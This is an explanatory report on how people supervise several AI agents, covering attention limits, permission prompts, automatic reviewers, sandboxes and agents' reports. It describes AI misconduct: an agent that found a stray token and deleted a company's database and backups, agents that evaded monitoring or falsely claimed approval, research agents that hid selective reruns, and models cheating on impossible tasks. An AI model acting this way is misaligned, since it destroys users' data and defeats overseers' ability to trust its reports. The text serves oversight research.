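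When agents share files, one agent's mistake can require the supervisor's attention several times. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Newer models may be less prone to this mistake, but the case shows why correcting a single agent may not be enough, since the error had also entered the shared files and the other agents' stored memory.

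### How experienced users run several sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the best description of how people supervise several agents in practice. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three. Each person's maximum was between three and eight, although one also described giving small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. The 70% limit also gives three for agents that each need 5 minutes in every 25, but Long and colleagues didn't measure those times, so the match may be a coincidence.

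Most of the 14 people started running sessions in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for an agent, and all of them found that coordinating the sessions took extra effort. One said that keeping track of separate features would leave the brain "fried quickly", and another, who ran five or six sessions, was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent.

Long and colleagues found five recurring practices, which they called planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. Planning meant dividing the work into manageable pieces and preparing the files, limits and success criteria for each. People often chose a main task to follow closely and checked the others later, which gave them an order for checking the sessions.

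Isolating meant keeping sessions from interfering with each other, and 11 of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't change the same files. Two ran sessions in parallel only if they belonged to different projects. One person who had let sessions overlap found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have. For the product manager, the equivalent is to hold back the help page until the password fix is finished.

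People kept logs because they forgot what they had asked for. One person concentrated on the details in one window, then returned to another and could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given there. Seven people wrote down decisions and results in files, and one of them kept a separate file for each task with the plan, what the agent had tried, and what remained. Such a file helps the person resume the task, and the next session can also start from it.

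Observing meant seeing the state of every session without opening each one. Ten people arranged their screens to do this at a glance, but the windows were then so small that they easily missed details. Triaging meant deciding which session to deal with first. People usually stepped in because an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but people missed them most often. As with the drones, the agents waited because nobody had noticed that they needed a response, and people often discovered much later that a session had stopped.

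### A trial of a tool for several sessions

Long and colleagues then built a tool around the five practices, also called ParallelPilot. It identifies tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file, keeps a summary of each session, and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. In a trial, 16 developers worked on one small software project using a coding agent with the tool and on another using the agent alone. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The developers rated their experience from 1 to 7.

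| Average for 16 developers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt confident about redirecting agents | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The developers finished tasks 63% faster with the tool and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported being much better at noticing which agents needed them. The small rises in control, confidence and trust were not statistically significant, though with only 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a developer who knows that an agent has stopped may still not know whether its approach is right or how to correct it. Nine of the 16 saw no difference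 in how easy the output was to verify with or without the tool. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work closely.

The trial's most important limit is that Long and colleagues left out reviewing and merging code to concentrate on coordination. They confirmed that each finished task had changed the program, but they did not assess the quality of the changes. The tool reduced the average time per task from about 3.7 minutes to 2.2. If each task had also needed 5 minutes of undivided review, the totals would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would have been about 20% instead of 63%. The gain would be smaller still in fields where checking takes longer than it does in software.

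Some of the gain may have come from advice rather than the tool. Before using it, the developers watched a five-minute video that explained the five practices. Of the eight who had the tool for their first project, six said they applied what they had learned to the second project, when they no longer had it. One example was asking the agent which tasks would change the same files, which a supervisor could do with any agent.

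### When an agent should ask and when it should search

An agent can spare its supervisor a question by finding the answer itself, but searching takes time and may fail. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one supervisor. Each agent lacks one fact it needs to finish. In each period, it can search existing records for the fact or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the supervisor a question and carry on while it waits. The supervisor is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

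Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact an agent needs, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has an 8% chance. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search a limited number of times before asking the person, and the limit should be higher when an interruption would be more disruptive.

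An agent that still has other work may do better to ask immediately than to search for the answer, because it can continue that work while it waits for a reply but not while it searches. The contracts agent should perhaps ask about monthly agreements as soon as it finds one, then continue with the fixed-term contracts. In one example that Wang and colleagues calculated, giving an agent one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% under the best policy. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the supervisor's attention.

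Letting an agent withdraw a question can have a similar effect. The agent can then ask early without giving up the search, because it can keep looking and cancel the question if it finds the answer. In another example, this lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but again raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues proved that no priority score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone will always put waiting questions in the right order. Their example has three tasks, which could be the password fix, the contracts list and the help page. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 units for the password fix, 1 for the contracts list and 0.5 for the help page. A search has a 75% chance of answering the password agent's question, a 10% chance of answering the contracts agent's, and no chance of answering the help-page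 agent's. None of the agents has any other work left, and the person is always available.

If only the password and contracts agents are waiting, the manager should answer the password agent first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If the help-page agent is waiting too, she should answer the contracts agent first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While she does, the password agent will probably find its own answer by searching, which leaves her free to answer the help-page agent in the next period. If she answered the password agent first, the other two would probably both still need her. The password and contracts tasks are the same in both cases, so no method that scores each task separately could put them in the right order both times.

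Wang and colleagues proposed a policy that accounts for several tasks sharing one person. It starts with the cost each task would have with a person of its own, then adds the extra cost that sharing creates for each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 18.2% lower than when agents always asked in order of urgency, 28.7% lower than when each agent searched once and then asked, and 30.6% lower than when agents always asked in random order.

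Agents achieved most of this saving when each made the best choice for itself and ignored the others. The full policy, which also coordinated them, saved only another 1.1%. In a separate set of simulations, the benefit of coordination grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone who runs three or four sessions therefore gains much more from agents that choose sensibly between searching and asking than from ordering their questions cleverly.

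Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct. The product manager approved a database command that she did not fully understand, and an answer given in a hurry may be just as unreliable. If people make more mistakes when more questions are waiting, each added question makes errors more likely, and agents should search more than the model's policy prescribes. Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with AI agents on purchasing tasks, but a script supplied the correct answers, so the test has the same limitation. They also assume that an agent knows when it lacks a fact, which was not true of the agent that used the old price list.

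### When the work exceeds the supervisor's attention

Delegating more work can add to an overloaded person's backlog. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI reduces the overload only if reviewing a result and repairing the faults that slip through takes less human attention than doing the task by hand. Suppose the manager gets 20 jobs a week that take two hours each by hand, and she has only 30 hours. If a delegated job needs one hour of review and repair, she has to delegate more than half of the jobs to keep up. If it needs three hours, every job she delegates adds to the backlog.

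When agents need more attention than a person can give, some of their questions go unanswered. Of the 16 developers in the ParallelPilot trial, 11 said before it began that they had missed changes in their agents' status. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses queueing theory to show that the expected wait grows without limit once requests arrive at least as fast as people can deal with them. Even with a shorter wait, an answer may arrive after the action can no longer be undone, in which case SARC requires the system to treat the action as refused.

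The supervisor also loses track of what each agent has done and why. Before the trial, 15 of the 16 developers said they had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising even one agent requires an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information. If agents pass work to each other, the reasons for a decision may be spread across the logs of several sessions. Reid and colleagues recommend that each handover include a short, human-readable record of the objective, the task, and which agents sent and received it.

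The least visible effect is that people check results less thoroughly. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said agents reduced their workload, but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Mentally overloaded people are more likely to take shortcuts instead of reasoning carefully. Reid and colleagues call the result "oversight saturation" and warn that it can begin long before a supervisor misses a fault.

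The fan-out formula can conceal this problem because a shorter check reduces interaction time, so it looks as though the person can handle more agents. Suppose the manager cuts her 10-minute check to 3 minutes. Each session then takes 8 minutes of her attention instead of 15, and she can finish 7.5 sessions an hour instead of four. But if 5% of results contain a fault and her catch rate falls from 60% to 15%, she misses about 32 faults in 100 hours instead of 8, a fourfold increase for nearly twice as much work.

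Sending more decisions to a person can therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer whose attention declines with every action a safety system refers to them. Safety was highest when the system referred only some actions, because a reviewer who received all of them began to approve them without checking properly.

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum review load for each person and measure how long requests wait and how much time the reviewer spends on each one. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also suggest planting known faults and comparing how many of them reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with how many they catch under their normal load. The product manager could ask a colleague to put wrong totals into a few of her agents'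 results, on some days when she is running two agents and on others when she is running four. If she regularly finds the errors with two agents but misses them with four, she should run fewer than four on that kind of work, even if she can easily keep all four busy.

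## Approving actions while agents run

Running agents also ask their supervisor to approve single actions, as the password agent did with its command for the customer database. She has to check the command before it runs, because she may be unable to undo its effects afterwards. This kind of check guards against harmful actions, but it can miss errors in the results. Opening last year's price list is safe, so she could read every request from the forecast agent and still end up with the wrong prices.

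### Five arrangements

Agent tools offer roughly five ways to control actions, and people often combine them.

| Arrangement | What it demands | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | A decision each time, while the agent waits | Anything the supervisor approves without reading or understanding it |
| A list of allowed commands | Writing the list, then answering prompts for everything else | Harmful uses of an allowed command |
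| A restricted workspace | Setting it up, and changing it when the agent needs something new | Everything inside the workspace |
| An automatic reviewer | Very little attention, plus some computing cost and delay | Actions the reviewer misjudges |
| No check | Nothing | Everything the agent can reach |

A rule that allows a command often permits more than it seems to. For example, an agent allowed to run Python can run any program it writes in that language, including one that deletes files. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad. Even if those are percentages of the rule-writers rather than of all active users, about half of the rule-writers had allowed almost every command. In addition, 25% of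 interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many people who seem to approve actions by hand therefore never see the commands that could do the most damage.

A restricted workspace, or sandbox, limits which files and networks an agent can use. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in Codex the agent works freely inside the workspace and needs approval only to go beyond it. This suits the contracts agent, which needs only a folder of contracts, but it suits the password agent less well because somebody eventually has to let that agent's work reach the real system. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring, and says that any network access weakens the isolation.

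An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in the supervisor's place. Codex has had one since April 2026. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer makes the decisions at the workspace boundary, and sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

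Claude Code's version, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project without review, because the user can reverse the edits later. Other actions go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning through it. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

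In Anthropic's tests of an early version, adding the second look to the quick filter cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The reviewer judges what the supervisor has authorised from her words, so she has another reason to include exact limits in the instruction.

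Authorisation is harder to judge when one agent starts another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore also reviews the handover, and reviews the second agent's actions again before the result comes back.

An automatic reviewer seems to add little to the cost of running agents. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* estimates that the company's reviewer adds 3% to 5% to the cost of a session and 6% to 8% to its duration. A cheaper setting adds 1% to 3% to the cost. In the company's own test, that setting caught 88.4% of serious failures and blocked fewer than 1% of harmless actions. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but even double the added cost would be small compared with the cost of a person's time.

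### What people do with prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve out of habit. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

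The contrast with plans isn't conclusive either. A plan usually contains something the supervisor would do differently, so she may reject it to steer the work rather than because she found a fault. Still, the 39% shows that the same people are willing to say no when a request is about something they understand and care about.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

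People refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed.

By those counts, a person would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and people caught 6 of them, or about 5%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Together, people and auto mode would have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone.

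People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts. If four agents each raised 30 requests in a morning, the product manager would pass 50 prompts well before lunch.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied similar lapses since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. The participants missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and the fall from 17% to 5% looks like an example.

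But the decline as testers tired accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If they had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Regular breaks would do little good, because testers approved five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

The rarity of dangerous commands is a likelier cause. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. A supervisor approving commands also gets no sign that she has stopped reading them, because approving them unread does no harm until a dangerous one arrives.

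Expecting a command to be safe is reasonable, but it is a poor basis for approving it. A supervisor should refuse when

q × L > (1 − q) × w

where q is the chance that the command is dangerous, L is the loss if she approves a dangerous one, and w is the time she wastes by refusing a safe one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the one on her screen has a feature that is 50 times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. The chance that it is dangerous is still only about 5%. If a needless refusal wastes two minutes, she should nevertheless refuse whenever a mistake would lose her more than 40 minutes. Someone who approves because the command is "probably fine" is right about the probability and wrong about the decision.

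L was close to zero for the testers because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not have destroyed anything of theirs.

### How much weight the comparison bears

The most serious objection to the test is that a developer who might lose a year of work has more reason to read the prompts than a test participant, and knows which folders matter. Experienced users also supervise partly by interrupting the agent, but the test counts only refusals at the prompt. Anthropic, which ran the study, also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that people in business teams who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code updates.

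The planted commands may also have been easier for the automatic reviewer to catch. It checks whether an action fits what the user requested, and a command from outside the task probably doesn't. Claude's own overreaching is usually related to the request, which may be why the early version caught only 83% of the 52 real cases. The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

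Still, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. The testers also should have had an easier time, since they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic replies to critics of automatic review that it should be compared with how people actually use prompts, including their broad rules and skipped checks. That is a good argument for the average user, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor who reads every command carefully. Anthropic concedes that for her, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

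Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, though this evidence is weaker. A model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety system had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions can differ between two equally safe modes, because the safety system may flag one mode's sessions more often. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 24 in each did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. When an automatic reviewer blocks an action, the session might well be flagged even though no harm was done. People also choose their mode, and may choose differently for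 risky work.

At the payroll company Gusto, the reviewer blocks at least one action in about 10% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the reviewer is effective, but mistaken blocks alone could produce nearly the same rate. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken block.

In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the newest Claude models with hostile instructions succeeded in auto mode. Without a reviewer, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. The 720 attempts consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate in auto mode is 0.4% if all the tries are independent, but 4% if only the scenarios are independent.

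The 11% that auto mode missed in the tester study matters more as agents take more actions. If the product manager switches to auto mode and runs ten times as many sessions of the same kind, more dangerous commands will get through than when she was approving prompts badly.

On 14 August 2026, automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. The company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

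### Limiting what a mistake can destroy

Every reviewer misses some harmful actions, so it also helps to limit the damage those actions can do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), better models have made failures less likely, but the possible harm grows as people give agents more access.

In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions per session that call for review, one such action in 1,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous action wastes 5,000 minutes. With no check, the average loss is 500 minutes a session. A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each prompt and catches 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces the average loss to 465 minutes, including her own time. An automatic reviewer that catches 89% reduces it to 55 minutes. If the agent instead works on a copy, where a dangerous action can waste at most 100 minutes, the average loss is at most 10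 minutes even without a reviewer.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had no such limit on Friday 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes, when a credential failed. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens were not limited to one purpose, so it could also delete storage. Railway deleted the volume without asking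 for confirmation, along with the backups, which it kept in the same volume.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company eventually got its data back.

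Crane wrote the account about 30 hours after the deletion, while angry with both suppliers and in touch with lawyers, and it stresses the suppliers' failures. The company itself made the mistake of leaving a token where the agent could find it, though Crane says nobody there knew what the token could do. The post also quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The Verge rightly advises caution about this, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause.

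Narrow access would have prevented the deletion. The same command would have failed with a token that could only manage web addresses. A workspace with only the staging files and no connection to Railway would also have prevented it. In a similar case at Anthropic, an employee asked for permission to read billing data, and auto mode's reviewer caught Claude trying to assign a role with full control of the account. Limiting a token's permissions blocks attempts that a reviewer might miss, because the limits don't depend on anyone's judgment.

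If PocketOS had stored a nightly backup elsewhere, the agent would still have deleted the database, but the company would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. A backup protects against this only if the agent's credentials can't delete it.

A rule such as "If a credential fails, stop and ask" might have ended the episode earlier, because the credential failed before the agent searched for a token. But the project already had written safety rules, and Crane reports that the agent broke them. A written rule makes such an action less likely, but a service can enforce the pause by refusing to delete a volume until a person types its name.

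Crane doesn't mention a permission prompt, and one might not have saved the database. It would have shown a long command containing an identification code, with no indication that the volume held live data. According to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the volume had the same name in the test and live systems. Even a careful reader could have approved the command. An automatic reviewer would have been more likely to stop the agent, since OpenAI and Anthropic both intend theirs to block irreversible deletion and searches for credentials.

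Watching was no help either. Crane told Aquino that the deletion unfolded on the screen, followed by text messages as systems went down.

### Sorting actions before the session

The product manager can decide how to handle most actions when she approves the plan, before any agent is waiting for her. For each action the task may require, she needs to know whether it can be undone and who or what it could affect before she noticed.

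| Action | Can she undo it? | Reach | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the forecast in a copied folder | Yes, by discarding the copy | Nobody else | No check |
| Change the password program in a test system | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | Nobody until release | No check during the work |
| Tidy a folder that colleagues share | Yes, from a separate backup | Her team | Automatic reviewer |
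| Publish the help page | Partly, as customers may have read it | All customers | She reads the page, then approves |
| Email a supplier | No | An outside firm | The agent drafts and she sends |
| Change the customer database | Only from a separate backup | All customers | Test on a copy, back up, then approve the exact command |

Where she can, she should change an action so that it belongs higher in the table. For example, the agent can draft an email instead of sending it, or move files to an archive folder instead of deleting them. Limiting how many items an action can affect also helps, because the command to delete one file may be almost the same as the command to delete two thousand.

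Sending information out deserves particular care because it can't be taken back once someone has received it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes how an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Agents can also send information out through web forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the impact was minimal, but a form that orders goods or files a legal notice would belong in the bottom rows.

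The tools should enforce these decisions, because an agent may misreport an approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them and severe misreporting of success in a similar share. In some of the severe cases, agents added code to the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. If the manager withholds the password for the live database until she has approved the command, the agent can't run it there by falsely claiming her approval.

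She may then get three requests in a morning instead of a hundred. At five minutes each, they take 15 minutes, less than half the time a hundred prompts take at 20 seconds each. For each request, the agent should state in plain words what will change, how many records will be affected and how to reverse the change. The statement may be wrong, so she should compare it with the result of running the command on the copy. If she still doesn't understand the database command, she should refuse it or ask a colleague who does. The password agent can wait, because another hour without password resets harms customers less than losing their accounts.

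Organisations need to know how well their approval arrangements work across thousands of sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure how well they oversee their agents' actions, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how they allocate computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the oversight measure reflects a concern about people delegating to agents, which then pass dozens of tasks to subagents. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

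The oversight measure covers the company's ability both to oversee agents and to intervene. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also treats monitoring an agent and steering it as separate practices. A company can test both by planting harmless versions of dangerous requests, then recording how many its oversight stops and how long a person takes to halt an agent after an alarm. Even with a perfect alarm, a person at PocketOS would have had only nine seconds to halt the agent.

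## What an agent should report about its own work

If the product manager approves only three actions in a morning, she learns nearly everything else about her four sessions from the summaries the agents write at the end. The forecast agent might write, "I've updated the sales forecast for April to June with the latest figures. Revenue should reach $412,000, up 6% on last year. I checked all the formulas and the file is ready to share."

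Everything in this summary except "ready to share" could be true even if the forecast used last year's prices. The figures could still be the latest in the folder, and the formulas could be correct. The manager can't tell from the summary where to look for the fault. A better report of the same work has six parts.

| Part | Good version |
|---|---|
| Done | "I updated the forecast for April to June. Revenue comes to $412,000. I changed the Volume and Revenue sheets and nothing else." |
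| Not done | "I left out the reseller in Germany, because the folder has no orders from it after October." |
| Assumed | "I used the price list dated 12 May 2025, the newest in the folder. If prices have changed since then, every revenue figure is wrong." |
| Tested | "I added up the individual orders separately and got the same total. I did not compare earlier forecasts with actual sales." |
| Doubtful | "Two orders make up 18% of the total, and neither customer has confirmed." |
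| Evidence | "Each price in column F links to its line in the price list. The orders come from the export of 6 February." |

An agent can report facts that let someone else notice an error it has missed. If it names the price list it used, for example, a manager who knows that prices went up in January can see that the list is out of date, even though the agent doesn't know about the increase.

An agent makes hundreds of assumptions in an hour's work, and a list of them all would be as hard to read as its full log. A workable rule is to list an assumption only if the result would change noticeably if it were wrong and the supervisor is likely to know better than the agent. The date of the price list meets both conditions. A rounding rule that moves the total by a few dollars doesn't meet the first.

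"Tested" can mean anything from recalculating every figure to opening the file once, so the agent should say what test it ran. It should also name any obvious test it skipped, because the manager may otherwise assume the work passed that test. A passed test may still prove little, but the manager can judge how much it proves if she knows what it was.

Supporting evidence matters because a report is hard to assess on its own. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by agents, warns against trusting an automated reviewer alone. A review that also covered the files behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure.

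Some of the report needn't come from the agent. The tool that runs the session can use its log to list the files the agent changed and the commands the agent ran. The manager can then check a claim like "I changed two sheets and nothing else" against a record the agent didn't write. When Ding and colleagues audited research agents, they also examined where people had stepped in and how the developers had selected the results they presented. Only 38% of the systems came with any account of how someone had checked that a finding was new.

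### What a stated doubt is worth

Doubts in an agent's report are useful if the agent expresses them more often about faulty work than about sound work. Suppose again that 5% of forecasts contain a fault and a 15-minute check finds 60% of faults, so a check saves time on average when a missed fault would waste more than 500 minutes. If the agent marks half of the faulty forecasts and a tenth of the sound ones as doubtful, it marks 25 faulty and 95 sound forecasts out of 1,000.

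A marked forecast then has a 21% chance of containing a fault, and an unmarked one has a 2.8% chance. The threshold for checking drops to 120 minutes for marked forecasts and rises to 880 for the others. With 400 minutes at stake, the manager would check the 12% of forecasts that the agent marked and use the rest unchecked. Without the marks, she would have checked none. An agent that adds the same caution to every forecast, or never expresses doubt, doesn't help her choose which ones to check.

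Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty "because nobody downstream can tell the difference". Models differ greatly in how often they admit that they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and calculates how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, this "hallucination rate" ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

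The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on these rates. Imagine a model that answers 70 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 30. It gives about 88 answers, of which 18, or 20%, are wrong. A second model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest gives 52 answers, of which two are wrong. The manager could rely on the second model's answers far more, even though it knows less.

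The test uses short questions, and an agent at work can look facts up, so it's uncertain how well the rates predict what agents put in their reports. But an agent built on a model that tends to guess seems more likely to put an answer in rows of the contracts list where it should have written "not stated".

### How reports mislead

An agent can give a false impression in more ways when reporting on a long project than when answering a factual question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had agents try to invent a better way of training language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method slowed down training, and after adjusting for this, Epoch found that it achieved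 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently.

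When a reader sees only the best of many runs, chance variation can look like progress. Suppose a method does nothing, and its scores vary around the starting point in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the starting point, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points. The manager could be misled in a similar way if her agent tries ten ways of projecting sales and delivers the one that happens to fit last year best. Under "Tested", the agent should therefore state how many versions it tried and how it chose between them.

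The write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of new methods that did little, and they barely mentioned the earlier work behind those methods. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently already learned the human method, based its own solution on part of it without mentioning it. Owen and Bye note that the original two write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so someone who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong. Fixed headings such as "Not done" help because an agent can hide what belongs under them only by writing something false or leaving a visible gap. But the experiment covered a single task with a score to beat, and agents may be less likely to exaggerate when listing renewal dates.

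Honest agents can also misjudge their own work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers then assessed the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes the main system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The system caught its own fabrications and didn't cheat, but it reviewed its work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. The original researchers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

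The manager should therefore give more weight to the facts in a report than to the agent's overall verdict. She should also compare the report with her original instruction, because an agent may accurately report on a smaller task than the one she set.

Other reports are false. In Zhang's study of coding sessions, agents severely misreported success in about 2% of sessions. At that rate, a supervisor who runs 20 sessions a week would receive such a report about every two and a half weeks.

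Developers look for this behaviour by giving models tasks that can't be done, where the honest outcome is to admit it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible tasks on which two models cheated. (A system card is the report on safety and abilities that a developer publishes with a model.)

| Impossible task | Model | No instruction about cheating | Told not to cheat |
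|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using programs on a screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using programs on a screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

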